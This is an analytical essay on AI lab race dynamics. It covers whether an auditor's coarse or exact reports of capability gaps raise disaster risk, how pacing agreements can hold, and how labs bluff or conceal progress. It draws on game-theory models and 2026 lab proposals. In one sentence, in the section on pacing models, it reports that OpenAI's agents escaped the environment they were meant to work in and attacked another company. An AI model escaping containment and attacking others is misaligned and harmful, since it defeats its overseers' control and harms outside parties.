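With a threshold of 1.9 or more, nobody changes its behaviour, because the only labs that could learn anything from the message are strong enough to be fully careful anyway. A strict threshold makes the close message rare and dangerous. At 0.1, it goes out 7 per cent of the time. When it does, no lab takes more than about a tenth of the possible caution, and the risk is 89 per cent. The overall risk is harder to work out for thresholds below 0.9, because the wide message no longer guarantees full caution. For example, a follower 0.5 behind can catch up by cutting corners and still be safe enough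 to make it worthwhile.

### How much the labs mind losing

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that enmity might be high because the competitors are bitter rivals, or because the technology is so powerful that losing to anybody would be damaging. Even two labs that trusted each other could therefore have high enmity if each thought that the first to build a superhuman system would control the market permanently.

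Enmity decides whether the coarse message does harm on average. The table keeps *R* at 3 and the threshold at 1.

| Enmity η | Secrecy | Coarse disclosure | Exact disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 8.2% | 15.7% |
| 0.7 | 10.7% | 10.7% | 21.5% |
| 0.9 | 13.4% | 14.4% | 27.0% |
| 1 | 14.8% | 17.0% | 29.6% |

At an enmity level of 0.5, the benefit of telling labs that the gap is wide slightly outweighs the harm of telling them that it is close, though disclosing the exact gap still nearly doubles the risk. As enmity rises, labs react more strongly to the news that they are close, and the harm outweighs the benefit.

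The coarse message also does better when capabilities vary less. With η at 0.9 and *R* at 1.44, secrecy and exact disclosure each give a risk of 49.5 per cent, and coarse disclosure gives 47.1 per cent. Almost every pair is close in this case, so labs learn little from the close message. Only 9 per cent of pairs get the wide message, but those pairs would otherwise have run a serious risk.

In a race without luck, an auditor's two messages raise or lower the average risk by a point or two, while exact disclosure can double that risk. An auditor that reports only a range gives labs little protection if they are likely to learn the exact gap anyway through leaks or product releases.

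### When luck can decide the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues' version of the model lets decisiveness *m* take any value. They find that risk usually rises with *m*, because cutting corners is worthwhile only if a small gain in performance makes victory much more likely. Their main result is that exact disclosure is riskier than secrecy only when decisiveness is high. With *R* at 1.44 and η at 0.9, disclosure becomes the riskier policy at about *m* = 6, where a lab that leads by half a unit wins 95 times in 100.

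Their explanation starts with two equally advanced labs that know each other's position. When *m* falls a little, a small advantage no longer guarantees victory, so both labs quickly become more careful. Under secrecy, the typical winner is well ahead, so a little luck hardly changes its chances and caution recovers more slowly.

When two labs are level, a lab that cuts its safety by ε raises its chance of winning by *m*ε/4, and each extra win is worth η*s*. It also loses ε/2, because it would win half the time anyway. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = 2/(*m*η), which gives a safety level of 0.44 at *m* = 5. At *m* = 2, where a one-unit lead wins 88 per cent of the time, level labs are fully careful. The next table gives the risk of disaster at other gaps, found by solving the model's equations under exact disclosure.

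| Gap between the labs | Unlimited *m* | *m* = 5 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 56% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 41% | 5% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 0% | 0.1% | 1% |

When decisiveness is unlimited, labs are most dangerous when they are level and safe when they are far apart. At *m* = 2, level labs are safe, and the danger comes from a follower that is some way behind. Its safety level matters only if it wins, which is unlikely, so caution protects it from very little while taking away much of its small chance of winning. With a gap of 1 at this *m*, the leader is fully careful, while the follower takes 72 per cent of the maximum caution and wins about one race in five.

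This is the only version of the model in which the message can calm a frightened lab. In the opening example, lab A cut its testing because it wrongly believed that B was half a year ahead. With unlimited decisiveness, cutting testing would be pointless because a lab that far behind cannot win. If luck gives the lab a chance, cutting corners makes sense, and learning that the race is close makes it cautious again.

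The secrecy side of the published comparison is less reliable. Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula for safety under secrecy is right when *m* is unlimited, but at lower values it does not seem to be an equilibrium of their game. At *m* = 5 it gives the most capable lab a safety level of about 0.86, but that lab would do better by being more careful. Solving the game numerically at *m* = 5, with their values for *R* and η, gives a risk of about 30 per cent under secrecy and 39 per cent under exact disclosure, so secrecy is still the safer policy below the published crossover.

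The same holds at *m* = 1.6. A lab that knows only its own capability does best to be fully careful, however weak it is, if its rival is also fully careful. Under exact disclosure, a follower more than about half a unit behind cuts corners. Lower decisiveness still makes exact disclosure much less dangerous, since the table above does not depend on the secrecy formula, but it is doubtful that it makes exact disclosure safer than secrecy.

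At *m* = 2, with *R* back at 3 and a threshold of 1, the risks are all small, at roughly 0.5 per cent under secrecy, 1 per cent under coarse disclosure and 3 per cent under exact disclosure. Under coarse disclosure, the wide message is now the more dangerous one, with a risk of about 2 per cent compared with about 0.3 per cent after a close message. This is because a weak lab that hears the wide message knows for certain that it is far behind.

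An auditor therefore needs some idea of how decisive the race is. Decisiveness is probably high if labs are mostly scaling up known methods, and then telling them they are close is more likely to reduce caution than to restore it. Decisiveness is probably low if the next big gain depends on an idea nobody has had yet. We can't conclude more from the model because nobody has measured *m* for AI, and the labs may disagree about it.

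### Laggards with a chance

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Two states learn about a technology over many periods, and each moves up by chance through three levels of knowledge. In every period a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state at the third level has mastered the technology and can use it safely.

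In one illustration, the most powerful version of a technology that a state can build carries an 11 per cent chance of disaster each time it is used, and a version one level weaker carries a 1 per cent chance. Two states tied at the second level can both use first-level technology at a risk of 1 per cent, while a state at the first level has to accept 11 per cent for the same performance. If the trailing state is going to use the technology at all, everyone is therefore safer once it has caught up.

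Whether a state uses the technology depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that using first-level technology once ends the race. If that product is at most twice the smaller risk (0.02 in the illustration), both states wait until the technology is safe. If it is somewhat larger, the laggard takes risks only after catching up, so a tie is more dangerous than a gap. Above a higher cutoff, the laggard takes risks immediately, and a gap is more dangerous than a tie. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by taking a short cut. A runner who is much further behind gives up.

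The leader may respond by taking more risk itself, because winning quickly could end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. That motive disappears in a version of the model where a disaster harms only the state that caused it, but the comparison between a gap and a tie stays the same. With three states, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than a three-way tie or a single leader if enmity and the power of the older technology are both moderate.

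Making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous, which matters for an auditor who wants to offer labs safety research along with news about the gap. When enmity is low (0.3 in the paper's example), states always use their most powerful version if its risk is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard refrains, and above 20 per cent there is one in which the leader refrains too. A safety improvement that cuts the risk from just above 20 per cent to just below 17 therefore removes the reason for restraint. At high enmity, states are more likely to be using the dangerous version already, so safety research is more likely to help.

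*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* linked unsafe choices to the fear of falling behind. Its 338 participants moved forward 1 step by choosing safe development and 1.5 steps by choosing unsafe development. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, a player's odds of switching to unsafe development fell by about a quarter for each step the player was ahead. This estimate was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis controlled for the player's first-round choice. It came from an exploratory analysis, after the data had failed to support either preregistered hypothesis.

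The rival's last move influenced players more strongly and steadily than the gap did. Among players who had been safe and were level with their rival, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. The players could see each other's choices as well as their positions. An auditor who reports only the gap would not tell a lab whether its rival is cutting corners, and the experiment suggests that this information would affect the lab's behavior more.

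### Pressures that news about the gap leaves alone

The models above vary almost nothing except what the labs know. Several of the forces that make labs choose speed over safety would remain even if every lab knew exactly where it stood.

One factor is the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which helps them reach artificial general intelligence first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, each firm expects the technology's arrival to leave it worse off but races anyway. Dziuda explained in an article from the authors' university, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part,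 so it may as well try to win.

In that situation, telling firms that they are close corrects little. They race because they expect others to, and they already think that the outcome will probably be bad. More resources per firm always bring the technology sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect of those resources on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, firms with few competitors may spend extra resources on safety as well as speed, so restricting those resources can backfire.

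*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that the reward for being first to market can make firms deploy too early, and is more likely to do so when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also hold back to learn from what happens when a rival deploys. A lab that hears it is close behind could therefore hurry to deploy first, or decide that it can wait while the other lab finds the problems.

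Gan separates the pressure to race into three parts: impatience for the benefits, the share of the danger that falls on other people, and competition between labs. News about the gap directly affects only the competition. A lab that discounts the future heavily, or that would suffer little of the harm from a disaster, has those reasons to hurry whatever its position.

The danger to others grows if the loser's technology can also do harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues make overall safety depend on both competitors, since a lab that loses the race may still have built and tested a risky system. Each lab then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it is less cautious. When labs do not know even their own capability, with *R* at 1.44, η at 0.9 and unlimited decisiveness, safety falls from 0.8 when only the winner matters to 0.44 when both count equally. Frontier labs all release their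 models, so the second figure probably describes them better.

The number of competitors is the one pressure here that an auditor might affect unintentionally. The safety models fix labs' budgets, so no lab ever drops out. In several of the effort models, however, a lab that learns it is far behind gives up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result suggests that the remaining firms would then shift resources towards safety. Telling labs that the race is close gives a wavering lab a reason to stay, which could prevent that shift.

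## The message as a basis for joint restraint

In the models of caution, each lab chooses its safety level alone, and news about the gap changes that choice. Labs could also use the news to slow down together. Suppose they agree on a slower pace, and an auditor keeps reporting that nobody is far ahead. A lab that has kept to the pace then knows from the series of reports that no rival can have gone much faster, although a single report can't show whether a rival intends to slow down.

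### What the labs can see of each other

Labs learn about one another mostly from released models and public tests, and they cannot test a model that a rival is still training or uses only in-house. According to Curi and colleagues, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with an internal model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, which it had released only five days before announcing the proof. Anyone who judged OpenAI by Astra would have underestimated its capabilities.

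Astra existed for weeks before rivals could try it. According to a Chinese news report based on OpenAI's own account, 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks led OpenAI to confine it to a more secure research environment on 7 August, almost a month before its release. Over the following week, the company cut computing power for Astra-class models by 59.2 per cent and gave its other models 17.2 per cent more, which made up for about 85 per cent of the cut. These figures imply that total use fell by only about 2 per cent, so a rival watching OpenAI's data centres would hardly have noticed that its most advanced work had slowed.

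Outsiders can rank the labs but cannot easily say how far apart they are. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as holding models back and Google as having fallen behind again, after some had feared it was pulling away. A month later, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning.

Even an auditor with access to every lab would need a way to measure how far apart they are. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as an industry-wide measure, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. An auditor could calculate it for an unreleased model without describing how the lab built it. But Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which are sharing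 data on how fast their models improve, disagree about how to measure this. If two labs are two months apart by one measure and four months apart by another, an auditor with a three-month threshold could truthfully report either that nobody is far ahead or that one lab is. The auditor would have to fix both the measure and the threshold in advance.

### Racing or pacing

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* asks when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, below full speed. There is no danger unless the more advanced firm goes beyond what safety research can handle. A disaster may then strike at any time, and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its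 rival's capability at a smaller rate β.

In this illustrative example, safety research advances at half of full speed. A year of full-speed progress multiplies a firm's profit by 2.7 (α = 1), and a year of full-speed progress by its rival divides that profit by 2.2 (β = 0.8). The firm discounts future money at a rate of 0.3 a year. Once capability is ahead of safety, the chance of disaster is 18 per cent a year (a hazard rate λ of 0.2).

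If both firms pace, advancing exactly as fast as safety research, each expects to earn the equivalent of 5 years of its current profit. If both race, each expects only 3.3 years' worth, because the disaster will probably come soon. Both firms would rather pace together than race together, but each would also like to race while the other paces.

The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. With these numbers, if the chance of disaster is below about 10 per cent a year, both firms gain more from racing together than from pacing together, so no agreement to pace can hold. Above about 39 per cent a year, the danger to its own profits is enough to make a firm pace, even if its rival never reacted to what it did. Between those levels, restraint depends on the threat that if either firm speeds up, both will race from then on. This threat works only if each firm can tell what the other is doing,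 so this is the range where an auditor could make a difference.

### The time before anyone notices

In the model, each firm's new capability also stays hidden for a fixed delay *L*, until its release. A firm that breaks the agreement (a defector) can therefore go at full speed for *L* before its rival responds, which gives it a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). Both firms then go at full speed, so the rival never closes the gap.

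In the example, a delay of one year gives the defector a lead worth six months of full-speed work. Its profit is then about 49 per cent higher than it would be in a level race, for as long as no disaster happens. The value of defecting, in years of current profit, is

(1 − e^(−*pL*))/*p* + e^(−*pL*)/*q*,

where *p* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ, *q* = *r* − α + β + λ, and *r* is the discount rate. The first part is the profit from the period before the rival reacts, and the second is the profit from the race that follows. Here *p* is −0.1 and *q* is 0.3.

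| Delay before the rival reacts | Lead built, in months of full-speed work | Value of defecting | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 3 months | 1.5 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 6 months | 3 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 12 months | 6 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 18 months | 9 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

Pacing survives if the delay is at most about 14 months. The firms can tolerate a longer delay when the race is more dangerous.

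| Yearly chance of disaster once capability outruns safety | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 11% | 3 months |
| 14% | 7 months |
| 18% | 14 months |
| 26% | 30 months |
| 33% | 56 months |

Disclosure helps by shortening the delay before firms learn of each other's progress. Suppose the chance of disaster is 14 per cent a year and the firms release models nine months after building them. Each would then gain by secretly speeding up, so pacing would collapse. If evaluators inside both firms reported every three months on unreleased models, the delay would fall to three months and pacing could hold. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests this role for outside evaluators such as METR. It concludes that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before releasing new models.

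Disclosure cannot make the firms choose restraint, however. Joint racing is an equilibrium for every positive delay, even when racing is very dangerous. Suppose firm A expects B to race whatever happens. B's models will then outrun safety whatever A does, and A cannot get ahead of B because they start level. Slowing down would cost A money without reducing the risk. Both firms would prefer the equilibrium in which they both pace, but neither can reach it alone. An auditor's reports can keep them pacing only once each has a reason to expect the other to pace.

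The model probably overstates how long a delay firms could tolerate, for two reasons. First, it assumes that an AI system creates danger and profit only after release. A system can do damage during development, as in the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI's agents escaped the environment they were meant to work in and attacked another company. A lab can also profit from an internal system by using it to build the next one. Second, the model assumes that full speed is the same for every firm, so a lead stops growing once the rival reacts. If better AI makes AI research faster, an early lead would keep growing, and a defector would gain more from the same delay.

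### What a threshold hides

Labs may find a coarse message easier to accept than a fuller report, but its threshold acts like a delay, because a defector can build a lead of almost *b* before anyone else hears of it.

The length of the delay depends on the agreed pace. The auditor measures a lead as the time the follower would need, at its own pace, to reach the leader's current position. If both labs have agreed to go at half speed, a defector going at full speed takes three months to build a three-month lead. If they have agreed to go at three-quarters of full speed, it takes nine months, because the defector is only a third faster than its rival. In general, the time is *b* × *g*/(1 − *g*), where *b* is the lead and *g* is the agreed pace as a fraction of full speed.

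A gentler slowdown has to be policed for longer, but a lab gains less by breaking it. The next table keeps the chance of disaster at 18 per cent a year and assumes that safety research advances at the agreed pace.

| Agreed pace, as a share of full speed | Time a defector needs to build a three-month lead | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1 month | 4 months |
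| One half | 3 months | 14 months |
| Three quarters | 9 months | about 7 years |

In each case the auditor's message arrives in time, but it adds nothing if rivals would have found out sooner by themselves. At half speed, a three-month threshold is useful only if labs normally keep new models private for longer than three months. Astra stayed private for at least four weeks, but it is hard to say how long its successors will stay private.

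A strict threshold would shorten the delay but also cause false alarms. Progress depends partly on luck, and measurements are imprecise, so two labs that both keep to the agreement may still appear to drift apart. Suppose the measured gap between two honest labs varies from one quarterly report to the next with a standard deviation of two months, independently each time.

| Threshold | Chance of a false alarm in one report | Chance of at least one in two years |
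|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 32% | 95% |
| 3 months | 13% | 68% |
| 4 months | 5% | 31% |
| 6 months | 0.3% | 2% |

If labs respond to the first message that the gap is wide by racing permanently, a three-month threshold would probably end an agreement that every lab was keeping within two years. A six-month threshold would almost never do so. At half speed, it would leave a defector undetected for about six months, well short of the 14 months that the agreement can survive. An auditor who wants to support an agreement should therefore choose a fairly loose threshold. The auditor has fewer options when racing is less dangerous. At 11 per cent a year, the longest tolerable delay is three months, and no threshold in the table detects defectors that quickly while keeping false alarms rare enough.

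Labs could also respond more mildly, for example by asking the auditor to check again before anyone speeds up. If there are only two labs, one that has kept to the agreed pace can guess that the other is ahead. If there are six, the labs that kept to the agreement can't identify the one that broke it just from being told that the gap is wide.

With a delay, the rival eventually sees everything, but an auditor with a threshold never reports a lead smaller than *b*. This difference doesn't matter in the example, because any step beyond safety brings the full 18 per cent yearly risk. A firm that has decided to defect therefore does better to keep going than to stop just short of the threshold.

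If risk instead rises gradually from zero, small hidden leads may be worthwhile. In an illustration from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a hidden lead of 0.01 units would raise a firm's profit by 2 per cent, but the added risk would lower the value of that profit by about 2.5 per cent, so the firm would rather stay level. If risk rose less than about four-fifths as steeply, the small lead would be worthwhile, and a threshold could not prevent it. Firms that could see each other exactly could still sustain a slowdown until risk rose less than about half as steeply. Between those two slopes, exact disclosure can support a slowdown that coarse disclosure can't, at least if the labs have no other way to see each other.

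Both labs might gradually exceed the agreed safe pace together while the auditor truthfully reported that nobody was far ahead. The message only compares the labs with each other, so it would be the same whether they all kept to the agreed pace or all raced. A lab that has kept to the pace can still treat the message as evidence of the others' restraint, because it knows its own speed. Governments and the public do not know any lab's speed, so the message gives them no such evidence. They would need a separate report on whether each lab had kept to the agreed pace.

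### When a leader will wait

When labs start at different points, the follower in the model's pacing equilibrium goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader waits or advances only as fast as safety research does. After that, they pace together. The leader will give up its lead for a safer future only if the lead is not worth too much.

In one of the model's illustrations, the leader starts exactly level with safety research and its rival starts slightly behind. If the rival will pace after catching up, waiting leads to lasting safety. If the rival will race whatever happens, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by waiting and 0.3448 by racing at once, so it races even though the difference is small.

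With the earlier numbers, and a rival willing to pace once level, the leader waits if its lead is worth less than about seven months of full-speed work. If the lead is larger, it keeps racing and accepts the 18 per cent yearly risk. Telling labs that the race is close can therefore help them reach an agreement as well as keep one. A lab that feared its rival was a year ahead would expect the rival to refuse to wait. If it learns that nobody leads by as much as three months, it can infer that any leader has little to lose by waiting. The leader also learns that its wait will be short.

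The auditor also doesn't tell either lab when they are level, which is when the follower must stop going at full speed. The follower could overshoot by almost *b* without knowing it, or could claim not to have known.

*The IAEA Solution*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a different bargain, in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The name comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with peaceful nuclear technology and checks that they do not divert it to weapons. The pact is self-enforcing because a laggard that has received knowledge can still go back to racing if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side. The bargain can work where the leader can't credibly promise to pay the laggard to stay out, and it doesn't require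 either side to monitor the other perfectly.

When being first brings a high reward, however, rivals in the model can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A plausible reason is that a laggard very close behind has nearly an even chance of winning and little to learn from the leader, while one very far behind poses no threat that the leader would give something up to remove.

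An auditor with one threshold could not show whether the gap between labs suits such a pact. If it announced that nobody leads by three months, the gap could be the right size for a bargain or too small for one. The auditor would need two thresholds, so that it could announce, for example, that the gap was between one month and six. It could still leave the leader unnamed, at least until the labs began to negotiate.

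*Cooperating against Catastrophe* has no such lower limit, because level firms can also pace. Its firms keep all their future profits if they hold back, whereas the laggard in the knowledge-sharing pact gives up a technology it might have been first to build. News that the race is close should therefore help labs that want to slow down and continue as equals, but it may hinder labs trying to agree on which of them stays out.

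### What the labs have offered

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability is developed in a given jurisdiction. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing.

Amodei's September plan asks labs to take adequate time to make each model safe and to let outside evaluators embedded in the labs confirm that they have. It does not ask them to stop training models. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks, and Anthropic committed to accepting them whatever its rivals did. The later steps depend on others. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments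 would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". His company, Anthropic, has said that a pause by one lab alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's position is awkward. The company hopes to lead the industry towards safer practice by example, which works better when it is ahead, but Amodei accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. He calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. A lab that reasons like this might react badly to learning that its lead is thin, because it would have less influence over other labs and less room to manoeuvre than it thought. It might also find an agreement easier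 to accept, since it would have less to give up.

Each of the two labs announced a further proposal on 30 November. According to 凤凰网's *AI巨头同日表态* (2026), Amodei called for a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a new frontier model finishes training, during which its developer could not use it to improve the next one. Anthropic also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. InfoQ reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version on itself. Amodei thinks that even two weeks would prevent a new model from starting work on its successor as soon as it is ready.

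A gap message would detect violations of these commitments very unevenly. A lab that secretly skipped a 14-day wait would gain at most two weeks with each model, so it could do this six times before its lead reached three months. If the wait were 90 days, a second violation would take its lead past that threshold. A rival that ignored Anthropic's six-week postponement would gain about half of the three-month margin, and the auditor's announcement might well stay the same. An evaluator inside each lab could check a waiting period directly, from records of when training ended and what the model did next.

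OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", rather than limits on the speed of development. Developers whose models crossed certain capability thresholds would have to show that their safeguards were strong enough before going further. Labs can't tell from news about the gap between them whether either has reached such a limit.

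Euronews reports that OpenAI and Anthropic largely agree that somebody should measure progress but disagree about which measure to use and when to slow down. In the theory, firms that can't agree on a safe pace can't tell what counts as breaking it. Pachocki gave the disagreement some urgency in September when he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He was judging the whole field, and his point would hold whichever lab was ahead.

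Financial pressure works against joint restraint. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, Martin noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering. AI stocks fell the week the labs called for a slowdown. If the auditor published its message, investors who learned that a company had no real lead might become less patient with its caution, unless they believed that its rivals were being equally cautious.

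The proposals depend on collaboration between the companies and also, to some extent, on regulation, but President Trump has pushed back against slowing down (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to slow down. An auditor that reported to all the companies at once would avoid some direct exchanges between them, but the promise to slow down would still be an agreement among competitors.

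### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Critics worry instead that an agreement to slow down would suit whoever is already ahead. Karpf accepts that commercial competition encourages recklessness, but notes that the company calling for restraint was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. He objects to letting the industry police itself. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' fear that a slowdown among the largest companies would strengthen them just as many others were trying to catch up. InfoQ quotes harsher online commenters, including one who accused both labs of wanting federal protection before they had to face Google, open-source developers or China.

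Joint restraint makes today's gaps permanent if every lab must keep to the same pace. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, only the leader waits, and the follower may go at full speed until it catches up. That rule removes the leader's advantage, so a leader with a large lead refuses it. The critics' worry and the leaders' reluctance both concern whether followers may catch up, so a plan that reassures one side will tend to alarm the other.

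Small gaps make this conflict easier to settle. If an auditor reports that nobody leads by three months, a common pace preserves very little advantage among the audited labs, and the leader gives up very little by letting the follower catch up. The report doesn't help a lab that is a year behind or a company that hasn't started. A common pace would keep them behind, but an exemption would let them race towards the frontier while the leaders wait for safety research. The danger would depend on how close to the frontier they could get before the same limits applied to them. Chinese labs raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, but an auditor that worked only inside American labs could not confirm it.

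## Concealment, bluffing and false reports

An auditor without access of its own would have to rely on what the labs told it about the gap between them, and a lab that expects to gain from a particular message has a reason to distort the facts. How far it can distort them depends on what others can check. Nobody can check a chief executive's remark that rivals are close behind. A lab that demonstrates a new model to outside experts proves what the model can do, but it could also have kept the model to itself. A benchmark score is stronger evidence than the remark but weaker than the demonstration, because the lab may have prepared its model for the test.

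### Claims that nobody can check

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that take no money or effort to make and that the listener cannot verify. Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want partly the same thing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, model a sender who knows some quantity and a receiver who acts on what the sender says. They prove that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which range the quantity falls in.

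For example, suppose a leading lab wants permission to release its next model. A government agency wants the lab to use its whole lead for safety testing, so that a lab five months ahead would wait five months. The lab is willing to use most of its lead this way but wants to keep one month of it. Only the lab knows its lead, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 months.

If the agency believed exact figures, a lab with a five-month lead would claim four. The agency would learn to add a month, the lab would start subtracting two, and the figures would soon be meaningless. But the agency can believe a lab that says only "under eight months" or "eight months or more". It responds to the first with a wait of four months and to the second with a wait of ten, the middle of each range. A lab with a seven-month lead would like to wait six months, which is closer to four than to ten,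 so it tells the truth. So does a lab with a nine-month lead, which would like to wait eight.

The more the lab's wishes differ from the agency's, the less it can credibly say.

| Time the lab wants to keep in hand | Most detailed report the agency can believe |
|---|---|
| Half a month | 0 to 6, 6 to 10, or 10 to 12 months |
| 1 month | 0 to 8, or 8 to 12 months |
| 2 months | 0 to 10, or 10 to 12 months |
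| 3 months or more | Nothing |

The theorem still holds, although Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and repaired it. It implies that a lab's unsupported claim can work like a close message, with a threshold set by the conflict of interest rather than by an auditor.

Rival labs have much less in common. In Aoyagi's tournament, a lab works harder if it thinks the race is close. Every lab would like its rival to ease off, whatever the true gap, so all of them would claim that the gap was wide, and none would have reason to believe the others. A bluff works only on a listener who misjudges the speaker's motives or has no better information. Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles worked this way for a time.

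### Claims that a lab can prove or withhold

When labs can prove how well they did, investors can treat silence as a sign of a weak result. Suppose investors know that each lab has a test result between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and that a lab can prove its result or keep quiet. If investors assumed that silent labs were average, they would estimate their results at 50, so every lab above 50 would publish. Investors would then lower their estimate for the remaining silent labs to 25, and every lab above 25 would publish too. This continues until only a lab with a result of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this unravelling.

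Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a version of this for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer assumes the worst that each vague claim allows. If the salesman says the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer concludes that it only just meets it, so the salesman may as well disclose everything. Milgrom notes that Sanford Grossman had already made essentially the same argument.

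In another version, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's many results, so the salesman shows the best ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. It is sensible to assume the same when reading a lab's table of benchmark scores.

The argument depends on the buyer being able to tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom acknowledges this and points out that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Rival labs cannot verify that about each other, so they cannot tell whether a silent lab has made a breakthrough or has nothing to report.

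A lab also cannot prove that it has made no breakthrough. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) assumes this limit. Demonstrating an AI model shows that a lab can do at least that much, but not that it has nothing better. Voluntary proof therefore cannot establish that nobody is far ahead.

### When a lab wants its rival to know

In Kocourek's model, two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. Each sees only its own progress and chooses how hard to work at every moment. A firm can prove its first breakthrough without giving away any technology, as Samsung did when it published a video of a folding phone.

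The news affects a rival differently depending on how far along the rival is. The table shows a rival's effort when research is fairly easy and each firm can see the other's progress.

| Rival's own progress | If the other firm has no breakthrough | If the other firm has one |
|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| One breakthrough | 0.47 | 0.70 |

Revealing a breakthrough discourages a rival that is still behind but makes one that has caught up work much harder. The firm doesn't know which rival it faces, so it has to judge how likely the rival is to catch up soon. Kocourek measures the difficulty of research by *αr*/*v*, where *α* is the cost of effort, *r* is the rate at which firms discount the future and *v* is the value of the patent. When this ratio is below about 0.11, as in the table, firms never reveal a breakthrough. Above about 0.17, they reveal it at once. In between,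 they sometimes reveal it until a certain date, and never after that.

Once one firm has revealed its breakthrough, the other never reveals its own, because the leader would work harder if it knew its rival had made one too. Whatever the difficulty, firms do at least as well when disclosure is voluntary as when it is mandatory or impossible. This gives labs a reason to prefer voluntary announcements to announcements by an auditor.

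Kocourek later developed the analysis with Kováč. According to Ding, their 2026 paper works out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing its research. Ding also describes work by Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) on milestones that show both that the goal is feasible and that the leader has pulled further ahead. Firms disclose such milestones when the news would deter rivals more than encourage them. A leader whose rival doubts the goal can be reached therefore has reason to keep quiet.

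These firms can reveal a result without revealing the method, but if some of the method leaks, they have more reason to stay silent. Gill (2008), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, finds that a leader becomes more secretive as rivals learn more from its disclosures, and may rely entirely on secrecy when the firms compete strongly in the final market.

### When hiding wastes a rival's time

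A leader can also gain by letting its rival search for a technology that the leader has already found. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, model two firms racing to develop a product, where the first to finish takes the whole prize. Each firm can develop the product with an old technology or search for a new, faster one. A firm that finds the new technology can patent it and sell its rival a licence, or keep it secret. A patent doesn't always shut out a rival that has found the same technology independently, because the law may let the rival keep using it under a prior-use defence.

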